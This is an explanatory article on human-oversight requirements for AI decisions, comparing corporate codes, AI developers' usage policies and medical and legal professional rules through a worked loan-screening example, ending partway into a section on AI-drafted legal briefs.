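# Human oversight requirements in AI codes of ethics, and whether a human's presence safeguards decisions

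## What it means to put a human in an AI decision

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the supervision of an AI system by people who can influence its operation or effects. Company policies, professional codes and laws often require it when a system helps decide something important about a person, such as a job application, a welfare benefit, a diagnosis or a loan. A typical rule requires a human to review the system's output, or make the decision, before the output takes effect.

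The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that checks how EU institutions handle personal data, gives a fuller definition in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). There, oversight means that at least one person monitors the system's operation, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. The EDPS also warns that adding a human does not by itself improve outcomes. How much weight this warning deserves depends on what the human is there to do.

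### One loan, from data to appeal

Suppose a lender uses an AI system to screen applications for personal loans. A software developer built the system, and the lender is its deployer, meaning the organisation that uses it in its own work. The system recommends approving or refusing each application, but the lender can't pay out a loan or send a refusal letter until an employee signs the decision.

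An applicant enters her income, rent and existing debts, and the lender adds her repayment record from a credit bureau. The system uses these to compute a score, an estimate of how likely she is to repay, and compares it with a cut-off that a manager at the lender chose. Her score falls below the cut-off, so the system recommends refusal. The employee, who is the reviewer here, opens the file, reads the recommendation and whatever else the screen displays, and then either signs or overrides the system, which means rejecting or changing its recommendation. The lender has a decision only after this step. It sends the applicant a notice, and if she disputes the refusal she can appeal, in which case a second employee will review the file.

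Before the reviewer opens the file, someone has picked the data, the developer has determined how the system weighs them, and the manager has fixed the cut-off. The EDPS similarly notes that any recommendation may result from a sequence of automated steps. A reviewer who accepts a recommendation mainly because a machine produced it has in effect left the decision to the machine.

A person can also stand at other points in the chain, and which errors they can notice depends on where they stand. The reviewer sees one file at a time. She may notice that the bureau's record belongs to somebody else with the same name, but she cannot see that the system refuses applicants from one district twice as often as their neighbours. An analyst with the monthly totals can see that pattern but will miss the mistaken identity. The employee who handles appeals hears only from people who complain, and nobody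 appeals against a loan they should never have received. Bad approvals do show up within months as missed payments, but a wrongful refusal usually leaves no trace in the lender's books because the applicant never gets the chance to repay.

The EDPS considers review during live operation potentially the most consequential kind, because a person can still intervene before the output takes effect. The signing employee is in a position to do this, which is why so many codes focus on her.

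### In the loop, on the loop, in command

In writing on human oversight, the "loop" is the cycle in which an AI system takes in information, produces an output and acts on it.

A **human in the loop** must approve or make each decision before it takes effect. The lender as described works this way. A **human on the loop** watches while the system acts by itself, and can step in. The lender's software would send approvals and refusals on its own, and an employee at a monitor could stop a letter or suspend the system. A **human in command** decides whether the organisation uses a system, and when and for what purposes. The lender's directors would have this role, and might allow AI screening for small loans, forbid it for mortgages, and withdraw it if the results were poor.

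*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses "over the loop" as its third category, for people who set objectives and review aggregate performance. This is close to being in command, but it less explicitly includes the power not to use the system at all. According to the book, all three forms of oversight have weaknesses. Approving every decision gives the strongest control but is the slowest, and it turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. Monitoring keeps the speed but relies on attention that fades. Reviewing aggregate performance works at any volume but detects harm to individuals late. The book proposes combining the three according to the stakes. Our lender could have its directors approve the system's use, an employee monitor ordinary applications, and a reviewer sign off only on those above a certain sum or from vulnerable customers.

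The labels are imprecise, however. According to *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), set-ups called "human in the loop" range from trivial monitoring, through a single action at the endpoint, to involved interaction, with vastly different outcomes. In the lender's office, an employee who clicks "confirm" at the end of the process would count as in the loop, and so would one who telephones the applicant, corrects a figure and runs the score again.

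### A gate and a switch

Baum and Laux (2026) draw the line more sharply in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. They apply a causal test, whether the process would produce a decision without the person, instead of asking where she stands.

A person is in the loop if the process would not, by default, reach a decision without her. Her contribution is a necessary link, which Baum and Laux compare to a gate. She is on the loop if the process would by default reach a decision without her, but she can prevent, modify or override the result. They compare this role to a switch. "By default" here means what happens when nobody outside the process intervenes.

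Requiring a human's approval gives that person a different causal role from allowing a veto, though the difference can look like one of degree. In 2000, the engineering psychologists Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published a well-known scale that ranks automated systems by how much authority the machine has. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. If the person reviewing applications falls ill, a level 5 system leaves them undecided, but a level 6 system still issues its refusals once the time to veto has passed.

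On this account, a mandatory sign-off always puts the person in the loop, however routine it has become. The lender's employee is therefore a necessary link even if she signs four hundred recommendations a day and reads none of them. But nobody would say that she oversees the system, because a machine that stamped every file would produce the same loans and refusals. This is token review, human involvement that exists on paper but has no real chance of changing the outcome.

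Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone whom an organisation has systematically prepared for the task, and who is in a position to monitor consciously and intervene so as to reduce the risks substantially. They also make the stronger claim that oversight always consists of the power to intervene, and never of a human-in-the-loop role. Official usage differs. The European Commission, for example, lists human-in-the-loop arrangements among the ways to achieve oversight. The disagreement is partly about terminology, since Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles. Whichever definition is used, an organisation can satisfy a rule that requires a human signature and still have nobody who checks the system.

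Holding both roles is a problem because an employee whose signature keeps the loans moving is part of the operation she is supposed to judge from outside. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the people who carry out a task with an AI system from the people who oversee it. In its radiology example, the doctor who reads a brain scan with the AI's help is carrying out the task, and a senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses is overseeing it. By that distinction, the employee who signs the loans is doing the lending, and the overseer would be someone who samples her files. The boundary is not firm even in the paper, which also uses a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report for a particular patient as an example of real-time oversight. Gaube, Langer and colleagues, like Baum and Laux, propose several layers of oversight: people who correct single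 outputs, people who watch how the system behaves across many cases, and people who enforce the law and the contracts. With these layers, someone further from the work may still be able to judge it when the reviewer is too close to do so.

Timing also matters. An employee on the loop can stop a decision before it takes effect, for example by pulling a refusal letter from the pile before the letters go out at six o'clock. She can review last month's decisions and have the cut-off changed, which helps future applicants but not past ones. Or she can set limits in advance, such as barring the system from refusing anyone whose income it could not verify. Appeals don't fit neatly into these categories, because the employee who hears one acts after the refusal has taken effect but can still reverse it.

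Whether a human is in the loop depends on which process one means. The lender has a human in the loop if the process is granting loans, but not if it is producing scores. The distinction matters legally because the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

A reviewer's causal position also does not determine how she thinks. Baum and Laux distinguish a person who could have reached the same judgment independently from one whose judgment depends on the system for its content. A loan officer who can read a bank statement is the first kind of reviewer. After years of seeing every applicant with a score attached, she may come to assess risk much as the system does. She could still override it, but she would be checking its output against a standard she had learned from it.

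### How the requirement spread

People wanted to keep a human between a machine's output and its effect long before today's AI. Engineers defined levels of automation for machinery and control systems. Terms such as "human in the loop" have a particularly long history in the debate over autonomous weapons, where the lawfulness of using force can depend on a human's involvement. Data protection law applied the idea to office decisions, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation of 2016 restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing.

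Many AI principles were then published, most of them in 2018 and 2019. Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 21 major guidelines from governments, companies, researchers and professional bodies. Twelve of them dealt with "human oversight, control, auditing", while privacy, accountability and fairness each appeared in 17. The twelve included the principles of the OECD, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Google, but not the short lists from Microsoft and IBM.

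The figure is rough. Hagendorff's category includes auditing, so it may cover guidelines that did not call for anyone to review individual cases, but he also ignored passing mentions in all but the shortest documents, which lowers the count. He found only one text, the Montréal Declaration, that addressed democratic control of AI systems. Institutional oversight, meaning control by organisations and the public over whether to use a system at all, was thus nearly absent from the early codes. He also doubted that the guidelines had much influence on practice.

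One of the 21, the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, has remained influential for an especially long time. An expert group wrote the guidelines for the European Commission and completed them in 2019. They include "human agency and oversight" among their key requirements. According to the Commission's summary, AI systems should let people make informed decisions, and proper oversight should come through the in-the-loop, on-the-loop and in-command approaches. Organisations can use an accompanying assessment list to check themselves against each requirement.

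The same language is now common outside Brussels. In the United States, *Regulating AI* (2026) records that Georgia's recommendations to policymakers favoured both in-the-loop and on-the-loop frameworks in sensitive sectors, and that Oregon's committee wanted a framework for determining which uses need a human in the loop. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) covers 118 software project AI policies for people who contribute code. Of these, 88 require a human in the loop, on the ground that contributors should stay responsible for what they submit and be able to explain it. Some more recent guidance places less weight on the requirement alone. A checklist that the EDPS (2026) issued in May says that how well oversight works depends heavily on its design and on how organisations practise it, and calls for more formal and robust procedures where the risk to people is high.

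In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world and argued that policymakers had hardly examined their assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He found that they appealed to rights and dignity but seldom to evidence that a human reviewer protects either. If the assumption is false, requiring human oversight could do harm by making systems that should not be in use seem legitimate.

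The question is whether the employee's presence makes the lender's decisions better, fairer or more answerable. Better would mean that the lender refuses fewer people who would have repaid and lends to fewer people who cannot. Fairer would mean that it treats similar applicants similarly, and that someone considers circumstances the score leaves out. Answerable would mean that an applicant can find a person who can explain the refusal, can correct it, and bears responsibility for it. A signature might secure one of these without the others, because it gives the applicant a name to write to even if that person has never changed a decision.

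## What company codes and usage policies require

Only 12.4% of 2,972 companies, or about 370, had a policy to ensure human oversight, according to an assessment cited in the *SAP AI Ethics Handbook* (Lombana Diaz and Welsch, 2026). SAP, the German business software company that published the handbook, was one of them. The percentage counts policies, so the share of companies where someone actually checks decisions could be higher or lower.

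A company code binds the company's own staff and covers the products they build, sell or use. A usage policy binds an AI developer's customers, who must follow it to use the developer's models and can lose access if they break it. Both could matter to the lender if it buys its screening software from a firm that has a code and the software runs on another firm's language model. The software firm's engineers would then have to follow the code, and the lender would have to follow the model developer's usage policy.

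### What a review clause has to settle

If a rule required only that a human review important decisions, a lender would not know exactly how to comply. The rule might cover only refusals, or also approvals, interest rates and the scores behind them. The lender would need to know whether the reviewer must be able to read a bank statement, whether she must look at the applicant's file before the decision letter goes out or may do so the week after, and whether she can reverse the software's recommendation herself or only pass her doubts to a manager. It would also need to know whether it must tell applicants about the software, who is responsible for a wrongful refusal, and whether anyone will check that the reviews take place.

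A weak answer to one of these questions can undo a strong answer to another. An experienced credit officer is little help if she opens the file after the applicant has borrowed from a more expensive lender. An employee with full power to reverse refusals won't use it well if she has never assessed a loan.

### Bosch: control set in advance

The German engineering group Bosch announced its *AI code of ethics* in February 2020. The code starts from the maxim that humans should be the ultimate arbiter of any AI-based decision. It covers the intelligent products that Bosch develops and allows three arrangements for human oversight. Bosch uses familiar names for these arrangements but defines them in unusual ways.

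At Bosch, "human-in-command" means that the AI is only an aid, for example when it helps someone classify objects or organisms. "Human-in-the-loop" means that the system makes decisions without needing anyone's approval, but a person can override them at any time, as a driver can with a parking assistant. Most writers would call that "human-on-the-loop", and in Baum and Laux's terms the driver has a switch but no gate. Bosch reserves "human-on-the-loop" for technology such as emergency braking, where the system decides whether to brake within parameters that engineers set during development, and nobody can intervene. The engineers later test whether the system stayed within the parameters and adjust them if necessary.

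Bosch says that humans keep control in all three arrangements. With the emergency brake, they do this by writing the rule beforehand and checking the results later. The brake is for moments when the driver has reacted too late, and asking for her approval would use up the time in which braking still helps. But under Bosch's maxim, any decision is supposed to have a human arbiter, and there is none at the moment of braking.

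A loan office could easily use the same arrangement. A manager could set the cut-off, the software could send refusals on its own, and an analyst could review the monthly totals. Bosch also states that AI decisions affecting people need a human arbiter. That seems to forbid automatic refusals, but emergency braking affects people too, and the announcement contains no test for when preset parameters are enough. Lending at least lacks the urgency that justifies them in a car, since a refusal can nearly always wait until someone has read the file.

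Bosch's announcement gives little detail about compliance. The company planned to train 20,000 employees in AI over two years, in a programme that included the code. The announcement named no body that would check products against the code and no consequence for a team that departed from it.

### SAP: an assessment decides how much oversight

SAP has much more extensive rules. Version 3.0 of its Global AI Ethics Policy (SAP, 2026), which took effect on 15 June, binds all employees and covers both the systems SAP develops and the suppliers' systems it embeds, resells or uses internally. "Human Oversight and Determination" is the sixth of its ten principles. The previous version, quoted in *SAP's AI ethics* by the software vendor EPI-USE Labs, required "appropriate human oversight" and let teams choose between in-the-loop, on-the-loop and in-command arrangements according to the use, the state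 of the art and the risk to people's rights. That wording doesn't guarantee a human reviewer in any given case. In its training material, SAP describes a human in the loop as its approach in "most" scenarios.

OECD's *How SAP promotes human agency through its AI policy* (2023), an account by Duke University students of the company's earlier policy, describes an impact assessment that sets the degree of human involvement and a steering committee that steps in for select cases. A team that chooses less hands-on oversight has to do additional testing. Testing substitutes well for closer oversight with some errors and poorly with others. For example, testing on thousands of past applications can expose a skewed pattern of refusals, but not a mistaken identity in a single file.

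SAP sets a low threshold for closer scrutiny. It classes a use as high-risk if it meets any one of several criteria, including processing personal data, making automated decisions, possibly harming people's well-being, or belonging to a sector such as human resources or healthcare. Loan-screening software would qualify because it processes applicants' personal data. The AI ethics organisation then checks the classification, and the steering committee reviews the case. This is institutional oversight of a product, carried out long before a particular applicant applies for a loan, and it gives little indication of whether a person will later read that applicant's file.

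SAP prohibits some uses of AI regardless of who supervises them. These "red lines" include social scoring (rating people morally by their behaviour or personal characteristics) and surveillance that targets individuals or groups.

The handbook is meant to turn the policy into daily practice. According to Lombana Diaz and Welsch, who updated it in May 2026, every use case must undergo the impact assessment at the start of development. They also describe the handbook as a general guide that doesn't replace existing procedures, and the sources it collects as helpful but non-binding checkpoints. A development team that ignored the handbook's advice on human review could therefore be held to account only if it had also broken the policy itself.

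According to the OECD page, an employee with a concern goes to a contact in their business unit, who may pass the case to the AI Ethics Office, which convenes the steering committee. If the committee can't agree, a Sustainability Council makes the final decision, and the executive board ratifies it if the case has broader implications for the company. Both the committee and the council can halt the development, deployment or sale of a system. The students' main criticism was that employees may not be able to tell whether they have complied with the policy. For example, users must receive a clear and simple explanation of how the AI reaches decisions, but the policy did not explain what counts as clear or simple.

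Customers are largely outside this structure. SAP's *Global AI Ethics Policy* (2022) acknowledged that the company might have limited knowledge of how customers use its products, made them responsible for specific uses, and reserved a right to act if they violated the principles. In the 2026 version, SAP promises "reasonable efforts" to make the systems it delivers comply with its principles, while customers are "solely responsible" for using them lawfully and for their intended purpose. Separate AI terms set out what customers may and may not do. The ethics code therefore applies mostly before delivery, while a lender that buys a system from SAP makes all its loan decisions with it afterward.

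Newer products make it harder to see where a reviewer would fit. A compliance brief from SAP (2026) describes its Joule Agents, AI systems that carry out tasks inside a company's business software, as pursuing objectives over several steps without a human instruction for each action. Having a person approve every step would remove much of the reason for using an agent, so the company has to decide which steps are important enough to stop for. OpenAI took up this problem when it rewrote its clause.

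### OpenAI: from decisions to actions

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since 20 November, bar customers from "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The version from the previous October, *Usage Policies* (2025), had the same phrase with "decisions" in place of "actions". OpenAI describes the change as a clarification. In addition to decisions, the rule now explicitly covers transactions, submissions and any other step that materially affects someone's rights, safety, use of essential services or similarly important interests.

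The new noun rules out an argument that the old wording allowed. A lender could have said that its employee made the decision when she approved or refused the loan, and that everything afterwards was administration. An AI agent might then have reported a missed payment to the credit bureau, or filed a court claim for the debt, without human review. Those steps can hurt a borrower more than being refused a loan. The current text plainly covers them if they materially affect the borrower.

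OpenAI lists twelve areas: critical infrastructure, education, housing, employment, financial activities and credit, insurance, legal matters, medicine, essential government services, product safety components, migration, and a combined entry for national security, intelligence and law enforcement. The 2025 list had thirteen because national security and law enforcement were separate entries. OpenAI now introduces the list with "such as", so a step in another field could also count.

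OpenAI's policy doesn't specify who the human reviewer should be, what she needs to know, when she should look, or whether she must be able to change anything. Under the same policy, anyone who builds a tool that gives people tailored advice requiring a licence must ensure "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional", but a mortgage refusal requires only human review.

OpenAI can also make exceptions for specific partners, after considering the partner and its commitments, the proposed use and the safeguards. An exception may require written terms and applies only to the approved partner, use and conditions. OpenAI doesn't list the restrictions it is willing to lift, so the policy as written could allow an exception to the review requirement itself. The one field it discusses at length is national security and law enforcement, where customers need its approval and must still preserve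 human judgment and accountability over high-stakes decisions, including the use of force. The separate principles that OpenAI publishes for such partnerships refer to "appropriate" human judgment, which leaves room for negotiation.

### Anthropic: a qualified person with authority

The most detailed clause of the four is in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), which took effect on 12 November. Before a customer delivers a high-risk AI recommendation as advice, or uses it to implement a decision, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" it and have the authority to change it. Anthropic defines a qualified person as someone who has the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, and a licence if the law requires one for the activity. The reviewer remains responsible for the accuracy and appropriateness of the result. The customer must also clearly tell the person affected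 that AI was used.

The policy doesn't define "meaningfully", and courts and regulators have had to work out what such words require. Anthropic also sets no minimum review time and doesn't require that the reviewer see the evidence behind a recommendation. One could argue that a review without the evidence isn't meaningful, but a customer under pressure to process files quickly could argue that it is.

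Anthropic's requirements for high-risk uses now cover more areas than they did at first. *Updating our Usage Policy*, which introduced them, gave as examples software integrations that affect healthcare decisions and legal guidance. By September 2025 the requirements covered seven areas, which Punto Informatico's *Anthropic non permette di sviluppare armi con Claude* lists as law, healthcare, insurance, finance, employment, academic testing and journalism. The current list has eleven. Three concern advice given to an individual about law, medicine, or investments and taxes. The other eight concern decisions about individuals, in the areas of credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, access to healthcare, public benefits and services, and legal status and adjudication. The last area covers asylum, immigration and citizenship, as well as the outcome of civil, administrative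 and arbitral cases.

Criminal cases are missing from the list because Anthropic bans customers from using its models to make or even suggest decisions to arrest, charge, sentence or release anyone. A parole board that got such a recommendation from a model would break the policy even if it reviewed the recommendation carefully and made its own decision. Anthropic therefore doesn't treat human review as a sufficient safeguard in this field. However, it may tailor its use restrictions in contracts with certain government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate.

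The previous version required human review and disclosure for automatically generated content meant for publication, as the trade journalist Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*. The new list omits this area, though general prohibitions on deception and disinformation still apply.

The larger change is in who has to comply. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) limited the high-risk requirements to cases where a model's output is consumer-facing, and excluded dealings between businesses. A lender whose software showed its recommendations only to staff could have claimed to be exempt, even though consumers received the resulting refusals. The current requirements apply to anyone who uses the products to make a high-risk recommendation, with no mention of consumers. They also cover setting employees' shifts and evaluating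 their performance, where the output may never leave the company.

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents most of the revision as clarification, including the changes to the high-risk requirements. To a business that relied on the 2025 announcement, those changes look more like a new duty.

Anthropic further narrows the rule by exempting internal drafting, summarising or analysis that isn't itself the final recommendation, and carrying out a decision a person has already made. It also exempts applying a fixed rule or formula where the model exercises no judgment about the individual. The exemptions don't mention a person who asks Claude about her own symptoms without going through a business, though the policy covers individual users and medical advice is on the list.

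Where the law permits, Anthropic lets customers act on some favourable recommendations without waiting for human review. These are recommendations to pay an insurance claim, approve care that a clinician has ordered, grant eligibility for a healthcare programme, or grant or continue a public benefit. The recommendation must be wholly favourable, so a reduced amount or an approval with conditions still needs review. Loans aren't among the exceptions. Anthropic gives no reason, but an obvious one is that a person who receives a loan she can't repay may be worse off than if the lender had refused her, whereas a person who receives an insurance payment by mistake has usually lost nothing.

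### Machines need a different kind of control

Anthropic requires what Baum and Laux would call a gate for advice and decisions, and a switch for physical equipment. The switch requirement applies when hardware acts on a model's output without human approval and can move through shared space, apply force that could injure someone, control hazardous energy or materials, act on the human body, control safety systems, or run industrial processes.

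In these cases Anthropic requires a qualified person who can observe the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must stop or hold a safe state when that person intervenes or when it loses its connection to Anthropic's services. Limits on things like speed, force or dose must come from the equipment itself or from a controller that doesn't depend on the model's output. These controls aren't required if a qualified person reviews the commands before the equipment executes them, since the reviewer can then block a command in advance instead of having to stop the equipment.

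Bosch's emergency brake might not meet this rule if a Claude model operated it on the road, because engineers set its limits beforehand but no one can stop it while it is braking. The two companies may have different machines in mind. Bosch was describing a narrow system that makes one kind of decision within parameters its engineers have chosen and tested, while Anthropic has to write for customers who might connect a general-purpose model to a crane, an infusion pump or a delivery robot. In the fastest of these cases, the independent limits probably do more for safety than the observer, because they work even if she is looking elsewhere.

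### The four texts side by side

The SAP column combines the current policy with what is known of the company's assessment process.

| | Bosch | SAP | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Staff who develop products | Staff; covers systems SAP builds, resells or uses | Customers | Customers, and end users of their products |
| What triggers oversight | AI decisions that affect people | An impact assessment of each use | High-stakes actions, in areas such as the twelve listed | Recommendations in eleven areas; six kinds of physical action |
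| Who reviews | A human; engineers in the case of the brake | Depends on the arrangement chosen | A human, with no qualification stated | A qualified person, licensed if the law requires it |
| When | During use, or only before and after it | Depends on the arrangement chosen | Not stated | Before advice or a decision takes effect; during operation for equipment |
| Power over the outcome | Override, except with systems like the brake | Committee and council can halt a product | Not stated | Can change a recommendation or stop equipment |
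| Who must be told | Not stated | Users, as far as practical | Not stated | The person affected |
| Who is responsible | Not stated | The customer, for how it uses the product | The customer | The qualified person, for the result |
| Who checks compliance | No body named | Ethics office and steering committee | OpenAI | Anthropic's Safeguards Team |

Bosch and SAP are most specific about design and governance, which they control. Anthropic is most specific about the individual review, although that takes place outside the company. OpenAI describes in some detail what customers may not automate but lets them decide what counts as a review.

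### One loan under two policies

Suppose the lender's screening software runs on an OpenAI model. Credit is a listed area, and a refusal affects a consequential interest of the applicant, so the lender may not let the system send refusal letters automatically. Approvals also need review, because paying out a loan is a transaction with material effects. The lender therefore assigns an employee to review the recommendations. The policy does not require this employee to have lending experience, and OpenAI does not require the lender to tell the applicant that it used AI.

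If a lender's reviewer signs four hundred recommendations in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each, and the policy doesn't specify how much of each file she must read. It is also unclear whether the lender could send the letters at six o'clock and have her check them the next morning. The phrase "without human review" suggests that she should check them before they are sent, but the text doesn't expressly require it.

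Suppose the software runs on Claude. Anthropic's usage policy covers approving or denying a loan, setting its amount, rate or limit, and reducing or closing an existing one. It also covers producing a credit score or creditworthiness assessment for these purposes, so the lender can't treat the score as a mere input and have its employee review only the letter. She must be able to evaluate a credit assessment, must review it before the refusal takes effect, and must have the authority to change it. The applicant must learn that AI was involved. Reading nothing would clearly breach the policy, and spending 72 seconds on each file would be hard to defend for all but the simplest applications.

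Anthropic's text protects the applicant much better on paper, but a small change in the software can remove most of that protection. If a conventional statistical program calculates the score, and Claude only compares it with the manager's cut-off and writes the letter, Claude is applying a fixed rule and exercises no judgment about her, so the exclusion applies and Anthropic requires no reviewer. She receives the same refusal for the same reason, and nobody has read her file. OpenAI's policy is stricter here because it depends on how the automated step affects the person, whether or not the model used judgment.

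In a subtler case, Claude might condense forty pages of bank statements into a half-page summary, from which the employee decides by herself whether to lend. If the summary makes no recommendation, it seems to fall under the exclusion for internal work. But if it omits the applicant's second salary, the employee will probably refuse a loan she would have approved had she read the statements, even though she is qualified and has full authority. A rule that applies to recommendations doesn't cover this kind of error, which may influence the outcome just as much as a recommendation would.

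Neither policy applies if the lender trained its own scoring model without either company's technology. Usage policies apply through the supplier's contract, so two applicants with identical finances can have different protection depending on whose model their bank bought.

### Who would notice a missing review

Anthropic and OpenAI both monitor use and can withdraw a customer's access. Anthropic, whose Safeguards Team does the monitoring, may also warn a customer or throttle, limit or suspend its access. Rijo points out that warnings and limits are new options, and that the company previously acted if it "learned" of a violation but now needs only to suspect one. It can therefore intervene without first proving what happened inside a customer's business. OpenAI can impose other penalties too, and lets customers appeal if they believe it has made a mistake.

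These sanctions could affect companies far down the supply chain. In *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), a note for businesses, the law firm Marks & Clerk warns that a company running a customer-facing chatbot on Claude may be at risk from its users' behaviour, and suggests reviewing its terms of use. Similarly, if a firm that sells loan software could lose access to the model because of one careless lender, its whole product is at risk, so it has a reason to require human review in its own contracts.

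Detecting the breach is harder than punishing it. A request for help with a weapon is itself evidence of a violation, but a request to the model looks the same whether or not the employee who signs the refusal reads the file. A developer might notice that a customer has connected a model directly to the system that sends the letters. It can't tell from the exchange with the model how long the employee looked at the screen, or whether her manager allows her to disagree. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's usage policy requires customers to keep records of reviews or report how often reviewers change a recommendation. SAP does require its own systems to have logging capabilities that support monitoring and accountability, and a deployer could use such logs to find reviewers who never open a file.

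Neither usage policy gives figures on action against customers who skipped a required review. The misuse that Anthropic says informed its 2026 revision involved influence operations, weapons development and surveillance, not skipped reviews.

The applicant is the person most likely to suspect that nobody read her file. SAP lets outsiders affected by an AI system raise concerns anonymously through a reporting tool, according to Lombana Diaz and Welsch. Anthropic invites emailed reports of inaccurate, biased or harmful outputs. But its disclosure rule doesn't require the lender to name Anthropic, Claude or the model, so an applicant can learn that AI was used in refusing her loan without learning which company to contact.

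## What professional codes require

A professional code binds a practitioner whatever product they use, whereas a developer's usage policy binds a customer only while it buys from that developer. A doctor who reads a scan with AI owes her patient the same care whether her hospital bought the software, built it or found it free online, and a developer's terms can't release her from that duty.

A clinician can lose her licence. BMJ's *AI in healthcare* (2023) points out that clinicians answer to professional regulators in a way that AI systems and their developers do not. But most of the associations that write the best-known codes do not license anyone. Their codes gain force when a medical board, court or state bar adopts them, or treats them as evidence of what a competent professional would do.

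An employee who approves personal loans usually doesn't belong to a profession with a board that can bar members from practice. If she approves files without reading them, her employer can dismiss her, but no board can stop another lender from hiring her.

Lawyers' lapses are also easier to discover than lapses in a loan file, because an opponent has every reason to read a lawyer's work closely and nobody outside the lender reads a loan file that way. *VSB Seeks Comment on Proposed Legal Ethics Opinion 1902* (Virginia State Bar, 2026) addresses whether a lawyer must look for misstatements of law or fact in an opponent's court filing and tell the court, and when the lawyer must report the opponent for discipline.

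### Medicine: a licensed physician decides

The World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) has the strictest wording for doctors. The association, a federation of national medical associations, adopted it in October 2025 to replace a 2019 statement. Its "physician-in-the-loop" principle requires a licensed physician, "rather than any user", to review all AI outputs and keep final authority over them before they shape clinical care. In Baum and Laux's terms, this review is a gate. A physician who works in a team should consult the other licensed professionals adequately but can't pass the ultimate clinical responsibility to them.

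It is hard to take "all" literally, because the same statement accepts that AI may perform specific, well-defined tasks independently, provided that humans remain accountable. An insulin pump, for example, may adjust its dose every few minutes through the night. A doctor can't see each adjustment before it affects the patient, so she can review only the choice of pump and the limits she sets on it. The WMA doesn't list the tasks that AI may perform independently, and it asks only for "appropriate human oversight" of administrative systems. People could disagree about whether a program that ranks patients on a surgical waiting list is administrative or clinical.

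The WMA also wants doctors to remain able to review AI recommendations. It calls on healthcare organisations to provide periodic skills maintenance, refresher training in simulations, and documented procedures for working when the AI is unavailable. It also wants mechanisms that compare AI recommendations with final clinical decisions, which would reveal when a doctor never disagrees with the software. But it forbids anyone to repurpose data about clinicians to penalise them. The ban is defensible, since doctors who feared being penalised might occasionally override the system for show. However, it also means that the best evidence of token review would be of little use against the doctor responsible.

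The American Medical Association (AMA) addresses the reviewer's competence more directly. Its policy *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care*, which its delegates adopted in November 2024, requires "qualified human intervention points" in clinical decisions that AI influences. It defines a qualified human as a licensed physician with the training to provide the same service without AI. Anthropic asks only that the reviewer be able to evaluate the output. A family doctor who uses AI to read retinal images that she couldn't read herself wouldn't meet the AMA's definition, although this may be where the software helps her patients most.

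Under AMA policy, the greater the potential harm, the earlier in the care plan the physician should apply her own judgment. A human able to override the model should be in the loop "with few exceptions", which the policy doesn't list. The policy allows no exceptions to its rule that AI may not generate records or messages on a physician's behalf without her consent and final review.

An earlier AMA policy calls for a human to examine the patient's records before an insurer denies care, and for reviewers who have no incentive to deny it. In June 2026, AMA delegates went further and opposed replacing physician review of coverage with autonomous or semi-autonomous AI, according to *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (Physicians Practice, 2026). They also resolved to seek laws requiring autonomous clinical tools to work only at the treating physician's direction, according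 to *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026). By then, Utah was piloting autonomous prescribing.

Much of this is aimed at lawmakers, insurers and developers. The AMA's Code of Medical Ethics is a separate text, and in November 2024 it contained no guidance specific to AI, so its general duties applied. If a doctor signed an AI-written discharge summary without reading it, a medical board would probably rely on ordinary duties of competence and accurate record-keeping, and would not need the AMA's definition of a qualified human. The American College of Physicians, which represents internal medicine specialists, similarly centred a position paper published in August on independent clinical judgment, according to Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026).

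### Law: the checking depends on the tool and the task

The American Bar Association (ABA) issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI in July 2024. It interprets the ABA's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which bind lawyers only in the version their state has adopted. Under the rule on competence, lawyers must verify AI output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. They may not rely on AI alone for work that needs their professional judgment, such as advising a client or negotiating a claim.

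Under one disputed sentence, a tool made specifically for legal practice, or used for a discrete task such as generating ideas, "may require less independent verification or review", especially if the lawyer's experience with it gives her a reasonable basis for relying on its results. Mississippi's bar copied this sentence into its Opinion 267. A commentary in the National Law Review calls the guidance wrong in both the original and the Mississippi opinion.

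Alabama's Formal Opinion 2026-01 applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI and AI agents and creates no new ones, according to National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026). In California, a state bar committee proposed in May amending the rules themselves to address AI, including those on competence, communication, confidentiality, candour towards courts and supervision, according to California Courts' *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026). The proposed comment on competence, quoted in Above the Law's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers To Verify Every AI Output* (2026), would require a lawyer to "independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" that she uses in representing a client. The comment covers all technology and does not relax the requirement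 for legal tools or for tools that have worked well in the past.

### A brief drafted by AI

Suppose the loan applicant sues the credit bureau for mixing up her record with another woman's, and the bureau asks the court to dismiss the case. Her lawyer has an AI tool draft the brief in reply, and within minutes it produces twelve pages that cite fifteen cases.

Opinion 512 requires a lawyer to have a reasonable understanding of what an AI tool can and can't do before using it. If the tool learns from what users enter, the lawyer also needs the client's informed consent before entering confidential information, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter isn't enough.

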